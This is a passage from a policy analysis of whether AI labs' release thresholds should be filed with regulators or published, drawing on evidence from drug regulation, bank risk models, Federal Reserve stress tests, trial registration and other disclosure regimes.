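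Hackers broke into the EMA in late 2020 and took documents about Covid-19 vaccines, some of which they altered and put online. The leak concerned a release criterion, the share of a vaccine's RNA that must be intact. In a 2021 *BMJ* investigation, Serena Tinari reported that EMA staff had worried in November 2020 about early commercial batches of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, in which only about 55% of the RNA was intact, compared with 78% in batches used in trials. Later batches were better, and the EMA authorised the vaccine that December. When the journal asked companies and regulators what percentage was acceptable, none would give a figure, so readers of the leaked emails couldn't tell whether 55% was dangerous or just lower than hoped. No rival is known to have benefited from the leak, but it gave people a reason to distrust the vaccine, and a published limit would have made it easier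 to answer them.

### What doctors were not told

Critics of confidentiality have a more serious complaint, that it can leave doctors with an account the regulator knows to be false. The best-documented example is the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil. In Study 329, a trial sponsored by GSK's predecessor, paroxetine did not beat placebo on either of the protocol's two primary endpoints. A 2001 journal article on the trial nevertheless called the drug generally well tolerated and effective for depressed adolescents. The article emphasised other measures, some of which the researchers had added later.

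The FDA could see this because it had the protocol and the data. In October 2002 it wrote to GSK, agreeing that Study 329 and two other trials had failed to show that paroxetine worked in depressed children and adolescents, and that the drug's label needn't mention them. The public didn't see that letter at the time, and US doctors wrote more than two million paroxetine prescriptions for under-18s that year. In 2003 British and American regulators warned against using the drug to treat depression in that age group, after GSK had sent them analyses showing more suicidal behaviour among young patients taking it. GSK pleaded guilty in 2012 to promoting the drug unlawfully for under-18s. In 2015 Le Noury and colleagues published a reanalysis of Study 329 in the *BMJ*, which found no benefit and more harm.

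There were other cases like paroxetine. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with the published articles. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, about half, but 94% of the trials published in journals appeared positive. In the 2015 comparison of rejection letters with company announcements, seven letters mentioned higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one of the matching announcements did.

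In these cases the fixed endpoint worked as intended within the agency, but confidentiality kept the result from the people prescribing the drug. The same could happen if an AI regulator held the invented lab's threshold in confidence. If the lab stated in its transparency report that a model had "remained below the threshold", an official might know that this was true only because the lab changed the calculation afterwards, but have no authority to say so. A narrow provision in law could require the agency to correct a developer's public statement about its own threshold when the filed version contradicts it. The agency could do that in one sentence, without releasing the tasks.

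## How bank supervisors receive and protect internal risk models

Large banks give their supervisors more of their internal risk assessments than AI developers currently have to give anyone. A bank that wants to use its own model to set its capital requirement must first let supervisors inspect the model, its data and its record of past errors, and get their approval. Studies have nevertheless found that banks reported risk estimates that were too low.

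### How a bank gets a model approved

A bank's capital is funding from its shareholders rather than from depositors or lenders, and it absorbs losses first. The Basel Committee's international rules, which countries write into their own law, set minimum capital as a share of risk-weighted assets. A €100 million loan with a risk weight of 50% counts as €50 million. Regulators fix the weights under the standardised approach, while banks using the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach estimate the risk themselves and put the estimates into a formula.

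The Basel rules, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), list four inputs: the borrower's probability of default, the share of the loan the bank would lose in a default, the amount owed at that point, and the loan's maturity. Banks using the "foundation" version estimate the probability of default themselves and take most of the other inputs from the rulebook, while banks using the "advanced" version estimate more of the inputs themselves.

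In the EU, a bank applying for approval of its internal model must show that it has used a broadly similar rating system in its own risk management for at least three years. It needs at least five years of data for its default estimates and staff independent of the lending business to validate the model, and it must regularly compare predicted and actual defaults. Supervisors read the documentation, interview staff and test the calculations. The bank also needs permission before it uses a materially changed model. US banks had to calculate their capital requirements under both the old and new methods for at least four consecutive quarters before relying on their models.

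The most useful of these conditions for AI is the "use test", which requires the ratings to play an essential part in the bank's own lending decisions. It is meant to stop a bank from keeping one set of estimates for business and another for its supervisor. Officials could run a similar test on the invented lab by checking minutes and test logs to see whether its staff had applied the filed 20% limit and exact interval to past releases.

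### The formula for a corporate loan

The Basel Committee's *IRB approach* gives the capital requirement for a corporate loan, as a fraction of the amount owed, as:

K = [LGD × N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)) − PD × LGD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) ÷ (1 − 1.5 × b)

- PD is the probability that the borrower defaults within a year.
- LGD, loss given default, is the share of the loan the bank would then lose.
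- M is the effective maturity in years.
- N converts a value on the standard bell curve into the probability of falling below it, and G does the reverse.
- R measures how far borrowers' fortunes move together. It equals 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) ÷ (1 − e^(−50)).
- b adjusts for maturity and equals (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)².

The risk-weighted amount is K × 12.5 × EAD, where EAD (exposure at default) is the amount owed. The 12.5 is 1 ÷ 8%, because the basic minimum is 8% of risk-weighted assets.

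The part with N estimates how many such borrowers would default in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand would be worse. The formula then subtracts the losses expected in an average year, because banks are supposed to cover those separately, and adds an amount for the risk that a longer loan will deteriorate.

Suppose a bank lends €100 million for 2.5 years, expects to lose 45% of it in a default, and estimates the probability of default at 1%. It then lowers that estimate to 0.5% without changing the loan.

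| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| Default rate in the one-in-a-thousand year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| K | 7.39% | 5.57% |
| Risk weight | 92.3% | 69.6% |
| Capital required at 8% | €7.39 million | €5.57 million |

The risk weights match the Basel Committee's own table, *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), which gives 92.32% and 69.61%. Halving the estimate therefore saves the bank €1.82 million, about a quarter of the required capital. For a €50 billion portfolio of such loans, the saving would be about €900 million. (Newer rules often assume a 40% loss for corporate loans. That lowers both risk weights by a ninth but leaves the proportional saving unchanged.)

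A supervisor would struggle to detect the change from a few results. Among 100 borrowers with a true default probability of 1%, there is a 37% chance that none defaults in a given year. With 1,000 such borrowers, the bank should see about ten defaults. If the true probability were 0.5%, it would see ten or more only about 3% of the time, so ten defaults would be strong evidence against the lower figure if defaults were independent. But defaults cluster in recessions, so a bank can plausibly blame one bad year on the economy.

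### What banks reported when supervisors could see everything

Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied the introduction of the IRB approach in Germany in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), using loan-level data from the central bank's credit register. Banks moved their loans to the new approach one portfolio at a time, so the same bank could have some loans whose estimates determined its capital and others whose estimates were still waiting for approval. In a 2016 version of the study, the researchers found that the estimates used for regulation understated actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The error in the worked example is 0.5 percentage points, the bottom of that range.

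Loans under the new approach had lower risk weights but higher default rates than loans still waiting to move to it. The severe recession in the years after 2007 would make many models look optimistic, but both groups of loans went through it. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk. Underreporting of risk was greater at banks with more to gain from it.

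Several banks often share one large loan, and because they lend on largely the same terms, their estimates of the borrower's default probability should be similar. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared these estimates using data that US supervisors collect on shared loans, and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. According to a 2014 version of their paper, the differences in default probability across a portfolio could reach one percentage point, enough to improve a typical loan portfolio's capital ratio by up to a third.

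The banks most in need of lower capital requirements tended to make the more optimistic risk estimates. Honest disagreement about borrowers would explain scattered estimates, but not this pattern. The pattern was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, where a low estimate saves more capital or is harder to challenge. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained the interest rates on the loans less well, so they seem to have contained less information.

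The third study, *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017) by Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng, covers trading instead of lending. Banks measure trading risk with value at risk, a loss they expect to exceed on only 1% of days. An accurate model should produce about 0.6 breaches, or days with a larger loss, in a quarter of 63 trading days. Across 18 large banks in North America and Europe from 2002 to 2012, when a bank's equity ratio fell by one standard deviation, it had about 1.3 additional breaches in the next quarter. Underreporting was most common when the financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most needed accurate figures.

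The rules of that period penalised breaches too weakly. A bank's main capital charge for trading was its reported value at risk multiplied by three, or by up to four if it had recorded many breaches in the past year. A bank that reported half its true risk and received the maximum multiplier would need a third less capital than if it had reported its full risk and received no penalty (4 × 0.5 = 2, against 3 × 1 = 3). Supervisors could also reject a bank's model, and the threat of losing approval probably mattered more than the formula.

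A supervisor can also receive a warning and do nothing. In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase gave its investment office a new value-at-risk model, which cut the office's reported risk from $132 million to $66 million just as the office was exceeding its risk limit. The office later lost more than $6 billion. US Senate investigators found that the bank had told its supervisor about the breach and the new model at the time, but that the supervisor had not followed up.

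This evidence weakens the argument that disclosure would make companies honest because an official can see their numbers. It strengthens the argument for collecting those numbers in a comparable form. Two of the three studies relied on confidential data that authorities already held, and could not have been done if each bank had kept its estimates to itself.

An AI regulator couldn't easily copy the German study because catastrophes, unlike loan defaults, are too rare to provide a record for comparing predictions with outcomes. It could use Plosser and Santos's method by comparing how several developers assess the same thing.

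### How regulators responded

The Basel Committee tried such a comparison, asking 32 large banks to rate the same hypothetical loans. It reported in 2013 that the differences could move a bank's capital ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction from a benchmark of 10%, though most banks were within one point. European supervisors now run similar exercises every year. For AI, an agency could send every developer the same file, with 6 successes in 60 tasks and a description of the safeguards, and ask whether its threshold would permit release. This would cost little and reveal differences that can't be seen in the published frameworks.

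Supervisors also re-examined models that they or their predecessors had approved. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank carried out about 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and made more than 5,000 findings. The corrections added about €275 billion to risk-weighted assets, an increase of 12% for the models it examined. Close review can therefore correct flawed models, but it took a large institution five years, and the models changed much more slowly than AI developers' tests do.

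The other main response was to rely less on the banks' own estimates. The Basel rules on the BIS website set a minimum default probability of 0.05% for most loans and bar banks from using the advanced approach for some borrowers, including the largest companies. In Britain, the PRA, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, proposed minimum values for several inputs and stricter instructions for estimating them. The 0.05% minimum would not have stopped the bank in the example from halving its estimate to 0.5%, which is still ten times the minimum.

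The output floor could reduce the saving. Under the Basel standard agreed in 2017, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give. If all the bank's loans were like the one in the example and had a standardised weight of 100%, the optimistic estimate would lower required capital to €5.80 million per €100 million lent, instead of €5.57 million. But the floor applies to the whole bank, so a bank with many cautiously rated loans could still benefit fully from an optimistic estimate on one of them.

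| Jurisdiction | Status of the floor |
| --- | --- |
| Basel standard | 72.5% when fully phased in |
| European Union | Began at 50% in 2025, 55% in 2026, due to reach 72.5% in 2030, with some temporary relief after that |
| United Kingdom | Due to begin at 60% in January 2027 and reach 72.5% in 2030 |
| United States | Older safeguard: banks using models must also meet the requirement under the standardised approach |

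The US position may change. The Federal Reserve issued three capital proposals in March 2026, and one of its governors, Michael Barr, opposed all of them in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026). He wants banks' capital to match the risks they take and the risks they pose to the financial system.

An AI regulator could set a similar backstop by letting the invented lab keep its own calculation but forbidding the release of any model with more than 8 successes in 60, whatever the result of that calculation. The regulator would then have its own standard, which is much more than a right to read the lab's. Bank regulators ended up using both fixed weights and internal models because fixed weights alone had treated very different loans alike, and internal models alone had given the banks too much discretion.

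### Confidential supervisory information

US banking law protects communications between a bank and its supervisors more strongly than ordinary business filings. The Federal Reserve treats examination reports, ratings and related correspondence as its own property, even when the bank holds copies. A bank generally can't publish its supervisory rating or show it to investors, and officials who leak confidential material can face prosecution.

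Exemption 8 of the Freedom of Information Act separately covers material related to reports prepared by or for an agency that supervises financial institutions. The agency doesn't have to show that the information is commercial and confidential, as it would under Exemption 4. Congress could close the gap for unredacted frameworks by writing an equivalent of Exemption 8 into the FRONTIER Act.

Under another statute, a bank that shares privileged legal advice with its federal supervisor keeps the right to withhold that advice from others, such as shareholders suing the bank. AI developers will want the same protection, since lawyers often help write the documents that justify a release. Without it, a developer could reasonably hesitate to hand over its frankest internal analysis.

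These protections have limits. US courts can order disclosure of supervisory material if a litigant's need for it is strong enough. In *BaFin v. Baumeister*, a 2018 case about a German investment firm, the EU's Court of Justice held that not everything in a supervisor's file is confidential. It also held that business secrets generally lose protection after five years, unless someone shows that they are still commercially important. A similar period would be generous for an AI lab's threshold, because the lab will probably have replaced its tests several times by then.

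Confidential bank information occasionally leaks. In 2014 a former New York Fed examiner who had joined Goldman Sachs obtained supervisory documents from a former colleague still at the Fed. Both men pleaded guilty, and Goldman paid $50 million to New York's financial regulator and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve. Similarly, an official who moves to a rival AI lab could do more damage by getting documents from former colleagues still at the regulator than by sharing what he remembers.

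Secrecy also hid problems at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review, led by Barr, found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. In 2022 the bank had also changed its assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits there, which made its exposure to rising interest rates look smaller without making the bank any safer. Depositors learned about the findings after the collapse. Publishing them earlier might have led the bank to fix its problems, or might have started the run sooner. The risk of a run is specific to banks. A customer who reads that an AI model only narrowly met its developer's threshold has no comparable reason to leave in a hurry.

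### Living wills

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required the largest US banks to write resolution plans, or "living wills", explaining how they could fail without a taxpayer rescue or wider panic. Each plan has a public section and a confidential one. The full documents can run to tens of thousands of pages.

| Subject | Public section | Confidential section |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structure | Main subsidiaries and business lines | How they depend on each other for money, staff and systems |
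| Finances | Summary of assets, debts and funding | Detailed estimates of the cash and capital each part would need in a failure |
| Strategy | Outline of how the bank would be wound down or sold | Step-by-step analysis, possible buyers and obstacles |
| Triggers for action | How they work in general | The amounts and calculations behind them |

The triggers are the closest equivalent in these plans to a deployment-readiness threshold. They are levels of capital or cash at which the parent company must support its subsidiaries or prepare for bankruptcy. If the public knew the exact levels, lenders might withdraw funding as a bank approached a trigger and so cause the bank to reach it. The hypothetical lab can't make that argument about its 20% limit, because publishing the limit would not raise the model's score.

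Regulators publish more of their judgement on these plans than they do for most bank supervision. In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly found that five large banks' plans were not credible and published letters explaining the weaknesses, such as poor estimates of how much cash a failing bank would need. Four of the banks fixed the problems that year, but Wells Fargo did not, and the agencies restricted its growth until it submitted an adequate plan in 2017.

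Like the FDA's rejection letters, these showed outsiders what the regulator objected to while most of the company's evidence stayed confidential. Such partial disclosure would suit AI thresholds better than the secrecy of ordinary bank examinations.

### Should the Federal Reserve publish its own test?

In its annual stress test, the Federal Reserve uses its own secret model, which the banks want to see, to calculate how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. The first test, in 2009, helped restore confidence by showing which banks needed more capital. Since 2020 the results have helped set each bank's stress capital buffer, the extra capital it holds above the basic minimum.

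The Federal Reserve (2019) adopted a policy statement on its approach to the stress test and began that year to publish more about the models' structure and main variables, but it still withheld many details. Banking groups sued in December 2024, shortly after the Fed announced that it would make the process more transparent. They argued that a calculation that determines a legal requirement should be open to public comment.

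The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed to publish the equations, variables and coefficients of the stress test's 21 component models, and to invite comment each year on the hypothetical recession used in the test and any material change to the models. The Fed argued that banks could plan better, outsiders could find mistakes, and investors could interpret the results more accurately. It cited Goldman Sachs's successful appeal as an example of useful feedback. Waller's *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) supported the changes because large banks' capital requirements depend on the test, and the public should be able to see how the Fed calculates them.

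Barr, the main opponent of the plan, described it in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) as "handing out the questions to the test in advance". He gave an example of gaming from the late 2010s, when some banks bought cheap short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession resembling the Fed's scenario. The contracts cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. They would have offered little protection in a real recession, because renewing them would have become ruinously expensive as conditions worsened. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

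Banks managed this with only partial knowledge of the models. Barr expected that if they had the full equations, they would buy more of the assets whose risks the models underestimated. If many banks chose the same assets, the system would become more fragile. He also expected banks to challenge only the assumptions that raised their requirements, so the comment process would gradually weaken the test. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he calculated that the proposed credit, market and operational risk models would have projected about $115 billion more capital under stress than the existing ones. The Fed said changes to its revenue model would largely offset this difference, but Barr doubted the offset would last.

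The Fed's analysis accepted that disclosure could encourage gaming and a "model monoculture", in which banks copy the Fed's model and neglect their own. It concluded that the benefits justified these drawbacks but, as Barr pointed out, did not estimate how much gaming would lower capital. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), by Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams, shows that secrecy has drawbacks too, because banks facing a hidden test may avoid useful but risky lending for fear of failing. Some disclosure can therefore be worthwhile even though it invites gaming.

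Barr's alternative was to stop using the test to set capital, raise the ordinary requirements to compensate, and keep the models secret so that supervisors could change them quickly. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, called this "poor policy", according to Banking Dive. Barr acknowledged that requirements under his plan would reflect each bank's particular risks less closely.

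In February 2026 the Fed proposed keeping banks' capital buffers at their existing levels instead of updating them with that year's stress test. Barr argued in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026) that this was the stagnation he had predicted. A one-year freeze while the Fed consults on new models is weak evidence of permanent stagnation, but it did leave requirements out of date.

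The Federal Reserve (2026) finalised the changes on 30 September by a 6–1 vote, with Barr dissenting (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The fullest account is *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, by the Chinese financial journalist 鲍. The final rules largely follow the proposal, and from 2028 the Fed will average two years of results to set each bank's buffer. The Fed expects requirements to vary about half as much from year to year, without materially changing their overall level. Nobody yet knows whether banks will game the published models, because the new system has barely started.

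### What this implies for AI tests

The stress-test dispute is mostly about a regulator revealing its test to the companies it examines, whereas compulsory disclosure would have AI developers reveal their thresholds to the regulator. The hypothetical lab already knows its 20% limit and its 60 tasks, so filing them with an agency gives it no new way to cheat. Barr's objection therefore has little force against confidential filing. It is much stronger if the agency writes its own test, or if publication lets one lab train its model on another's tasks.

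The Fed's old fear that a published test would become outdated also applies to AI. Barr cited the government's stress test for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as a warning, because it became formulaic and missed the risks that built up before 2008. An AI regulator that had to consult the public before replacing each task would fall behind much faster, since a new model can make a test obsolete within months.

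But an agency could publish its limit and its calculation while keeping the tasks secret. A lab could then predict how the agency would judge any score, which would address much of the banks' complaint about fairness.

The Fed also proposed moving the date of the balance sheets it tests from 31 December to 30 September, before it publishes the year's scenario for comment, so that banks can't rearrange their assets after reading the scenario. Similarly, an AI regulator could make a lab deposit a fixed copy of its model before officials choose the 60 tasks. If the lab later changed the model in a way that might affect its dangerous abilities, it would have to deposit a new copy and be tested on new tasks.

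## Whether disclosure changes a firm's internal standards

Banks had to show supervisors their risk models, yet banks that were short of capital still reported estimates that understated their risk. An AI developer that had to disclose its threshold might also make it look better than it was, or it might change the threshold itself. Supporters of disclosure hope developers would make their thresholds stricter. Most of the evidence comes from other industries, and most of it concerns information that the public could read.

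### Four possible responses

Suppose a new law makes the invented lab disclose its one-page threshold. The lab could respond in four ways:

- It tightens the standard, perhaps because it expects criticism, or because someone notices a weakness while preparing the page for outsiders.
- It loosens the standard, so that it is less likely to break it.
- It makes the standard vaguer, for example by replacing "fewer than 20%" with "an acceptably low rate".
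- It stops writing the standard down and settles doubtful cases in meetings that leave no record.

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a change in a lab's disclosed limit reflects a change in its internal standards. If the disclosed limit rises from 20% to 30%, the lab's staff may have become less careful. Or they may still apply 20% in private and have raised only the number that the lab can be punished for exceeding. The second case puts nobody in more danger, but it gives the regulator a false picture of the lab. A stricter disclosed limit can be just as misleading if the lab's models were already well below it.

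The fourth response, writing less down, would hurt a regulator most, since a right to see documents is useless if there aren't any. It would also be inconvenient for the lab, because a large staff can't apply an unwritten rule. The lab would most likely leave the awkward part unrecorded, which is how it decides when a result is close. A law could require a dated record of each release decision, including the calculation and who approved it. SB 53's five-year retention rule covers only text that a developer redacts from what it publishes.

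### When a laxer limit is cheaper

In a hypothetical example, an agency retests every released model on thousands of new tasks and fines the lab $10 million if the model's success rate exceeds the limit the lab declared. The lab thinks its next model has a 30% chance of exceeding a 20% limit and a 5% chance of exceeding a 30% limit.

If the lab declares a limit of 20%, its expected fine is 30% of $10 million, or $3 million. If it declares 30%, the expected fine is 5% of $10 million, or $500,000. Declaring the laxer limit therefore saves the lab an expected $2.5 million, although the model is just as dangerous.

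The lab would save even more by being vague. If it promised only "an acceptably low rate", and the agency had a 1% chance of proving a breach, the expected fine would be $100,000. The vague promise might also look better to the public than a limit of 30%.

The result depends on what the law punishes:

| Legal rule | Expected cost of declaring 20% | Expected cost of declaring 30% | Cheaper choice |
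| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million fine for exceeding the declared limit | $3 million | $0.5 million | 30% |
| $1 million fine for exceeding the declared limit | $0.3 million | $0.05 million | 30% |
| $10 million fine for hiding a breach, none for reporting it | Nothing, if the lab reports | Nothing, if the lab reports | Neither |
| $10 million fine for exceeding a 20% limit set by law | $3 million | $3 million | Neither |
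| $10 million fine for exceeding the declared limit, plus $3 million of extra audits if that limit is above 20% | $3 million | $3.5 million | 20% |

The second row is closest to current law, since New York's RAISE Act caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. A company with more than $500 million in revenue is unlikely to rewrite its safety policy to save $250,000. It might do so to avoid a lawsuit and headlines about a broken promise, which could cost far more than the fine.

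A limit set by law removes the temptation to declare a laxer one and also gives the lab a reason to improve its safeguards. If better safeguards could cut the chance of exceeding 20% from 30% to 5%, the lab would gain by spending up to $2.5 million on them. When a lab can choose its own limit, it can get the same saving at no cost by raising that limit. A fine for hiding breaches has a different weakness, because an honest lab could exceed its limit repeatedly without paying. Such a fine would work only if the agency could also make the lab fix the problem.

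Lawmakers could instead borrow the FDA's rule that a company needs approval to relax a drug's specifications. That would stop the lab from moving to 30% later but give it a reason to declare 30% from the start.

The table leaves out the business a lab could lose by publishing its limit. If customers' reaction to a published 30% limit would cost the lab more than $2.5 million in profit, the lab would do better to declare 20%. Confidential filing protects the lab's secrets, but customers can't react to a limit they don't see, so the agency would have to discourage lax limits itself, by questioning them or auditing the labs that file them.

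### What happened when heart trials had to name their outcome

The strongest-looking evidence that disclosure changes results comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

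Researchers registered all of the later trials in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing the results, but none of the earlier ones. Registration required them to name their main outcome, which made it harder to switch afterwards to one with better results.

Kaplan and Irvin looked for signs that researchers would otherwise have switched their main outcome. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If researchers had been free to call that the main one, about half the later trials would have looked successful, close to the rate before 2000. Kaplan and Irvin also found that the later trials didn't have harder comparisons to beat, since 64% of them compared the treatment with a placebo, as did 60% of the earlier trials.

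The sample is small, however, and other things changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less room for new treatments to help. The NHLBI also became directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside researchers had started most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say their design can't show that registration caused the fall.

Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, the year the registry opened, so registration can't have influenced their original design. If registration mattered, it probably did so by stopping researchers from swapping outcomes when they wrote up the results, which is valuable but different from making them choose a harder test.

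A second study, *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration policy*, avoided the problem of comparing different decades by using trials from the same period. It found favourable main results in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%), against 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). However, researchers who skip registration may be less careful in other ways. The gap was smaller when the study compared trials registered before researchers began to learn the main outcome (64% favourable) with the rest (76%), and this difference was not significant by the study's own cut-off.

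The heart trials give some reason to doubt that a confidential filing would work as well, although a dated copy in an agency's files would also reveal a later switch. The NHLBI was funding the trials and presumably knew the planned outcomes from the grant applications, even before 2000. If so, a private record existed all along, and registration added access for journals, rival researchers and critics.

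### Telling investors about mine safety

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required companies that report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. US mine inspectors had already been publishing these records online for years, so the law only made them more visible to investors. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, used this rule to separate the effect of showing the records to investors from the effect of making them public.

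The researchers compared mines whose owners had to file these reports with those whose owners did not. In a conference version of the study, Christensen and colleagues reported about 11% fewer citations for safety violations and about 11% fewer injuries at the affected mines. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* describes a working paper covering 151 owners that put the fall in injuries at 13%. Share prices also reacted when companies disclosed citations, so investors apparently learned about the citations from the disclosures, even though they could have looked them up before.

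The study also found suggestive evidence that productivity fell, as one would expect if miners spent more time on precautions. That evidence makes it less likely that companies were only improving their paperwork.

One reason for caution is that Congress passed the rule a few months after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. A listed company owned that mine, and other listed owners may have become more careful even without the law. Owners can also underreport injuries more easily than citations, which government inspectors write, so it is reassuring that both fell by similar amounts.

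For AI, the study suggests that where a company puts information can matter as much as whether it is public. A measurement rule on page 140 of a risk report may have little effect. Anthropic made some of its clearest statements about its research-automation threshold in a document for investors, although METR's findings came out the same week and probably contributed.

### Telling customers about water and restaurants

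Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to give customers an annual report listing contaminants and any violations of drinking-water standards. In *The impacts of the "right to know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) followed 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003. Larger suppliers had to mail the report directly to customers, and their violations fell by 30% to 44%. The Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure rules, reports that severe health violations fell by 40% to 57%.

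Because the earlier evidence came from only one state, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) repeated the analysis with national data from 1990 to 2001 in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* They again found that the basic disclosure requirement reduced violations, though the results for other ways of delivering the information were less robust. They also looked for evidence that suppliers cheated by cutting the violations customers would notice while letting others increase, and found none.

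But violations can fall without the water getting cleaner. Suppliers take many of the samples themselves, and compliance with one bacteria rule depended on the share of samples that tested positive. In 2009 Bennear, Olmstead and Katrina Jessoe reported that some Massachusetts suppliers had avoided violations by taking extra samples, which lowered that share. An AI lab could do something similar by adding easy-to-refuse tasks to its test until the overall success rate fell below 20%.

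The evidence from restaurants has held up less well. In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades for hygiene to display to customers. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores had risen, customers had responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by 20% compared with the rest of California. Other cities and countries copied the scheme, and writers on disclosure treated it as the model of success.

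*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) offers another explanation for the fall in admissions. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history struck the south of the state in the mid-1990s, apparently caused mainly by contamination at a single egg ranch. Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, too late to show the whole outbreak, and they compared Los Angeles with a region that included northern California, which the outbreak had largely missed.

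Neighbouring Orange County didn't grade restaurants, yet its salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. The researchers reran Jin and Leslie's analysis as if the other southern counties had introduced grades. They found an effect about as large as the one for Los Angeles, although none of those counties had changed its policy.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles had still fallen relative to California as a whole, but acknowledged that the difference was insignificant when they compared Los Angeles with the rest of southern California. Ho and colleagues have the stronger argument. Grading in Los Angeles may also have made kitchens in nearby counties cleaner, but that can't explain why salmonella had been falling since 1995, well before anyone posted a grade.

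They did not re-examine the other two findings, so Jin and Leslie's evidence on hygiene scores and customers still stands. But higher scores could partly reflect more lenient inspectors. *Fudging the Nudge*, an earlier study by Ho, covered more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and concentrated on San Diego and New York. The Transparency Policy Project reports that Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. Some inspectors may have become reluctant to give bad grades once those grades could embarrass a business. An AI evaluator might be similarly reluctant to report a result that meant a company had publicly broken its promise.

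### When the SEC began to publish its letters

None of these studies directly compares confidential oversight with public oversight, though one from financial regulation comes close. The SEC reviews listed companies' annual reports and writes to a company when something seems unclear or wrong. In 2004 it announced that it would begin routinely publishing these comment letters.

*The effect of enforcement transparency* (Duro, Heese and Ormazabal, 2019) compares private reviews with public ones, using older letters obtained through freedom-of-information requests. It measures how strongly a company's share price reacted to its earnings announcements in the 360 days before a review began and the 360 days after. A stronger reaction suggests that investors find the figures more informative. The reaction was about 10% stronger after public reviews, with no clear change after private ones.

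Companies with public reviews also relied less on adjustments managers can use to smooth profits, and were less likely to have to correct their accounts later. The effect on share prices was larger at companies whose big long-term shareholders watched them closely. This fits the idea that executives took the SEC's questions more seriously when those shareholders could read them.

Publishing its letters to companies may also have changed how the SEC worked. Boston College's *Greater SEC transparency leads to better enforcement and worthier shareholder suits* (2021) reports that Amy Hutton, Susan Shu and Xin Zheng found the agency sent more letters, and better targeted ones, once outsiders could read them. If companies improved because the SEC's questions had improved, the pressure came from the regulator rather than shareholders. An AI agency that had to publish its comments on developers'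 thresholds might likewise review those thresholds more carefully. It might also go easy on developers to avoid a public fight, which earlier research on inspections would predict, according to *Regulatory Transparency and Regulators' Effort* (2024).

The private letters weren't fully secret, because anyone could request them under the Freedom of Information Act, so the study probably understates the difference between secrecy and publication. New accounting rules in the same years could also have affected the results. Comparing each company before and after its own review removes much of that effect, though some reviews may have coincided with the new rules.

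### Who received the information

| Evidence | Recipient | Reported result | Main reason for doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart trials | Public registry | Trials finding a benefit fell from 57% to 8% | Much else changed around 2000 |
| Mine safety | Investors | About 11% fewer citations | Listed owners may have faced other pressure |
| Drinking water | Customers | 30% to 44% fewer violations at larger suppliers | Suppliers take many of the samples |
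| Restaurant grades | Customers | Higher hygiene scores; fall in illness disputed | The salmonella outbreak |
| SEC letters from 2004 | Public | Earnings reports about 10% more informative | The SEC changed its letters too |
| SEC letters before 2004 | The company and the SEC | No clear change | Outsiders could request the letters |
| Bank risk models | Supervisors | Estimates stayed too low | No comparison with banks that filed nothing |

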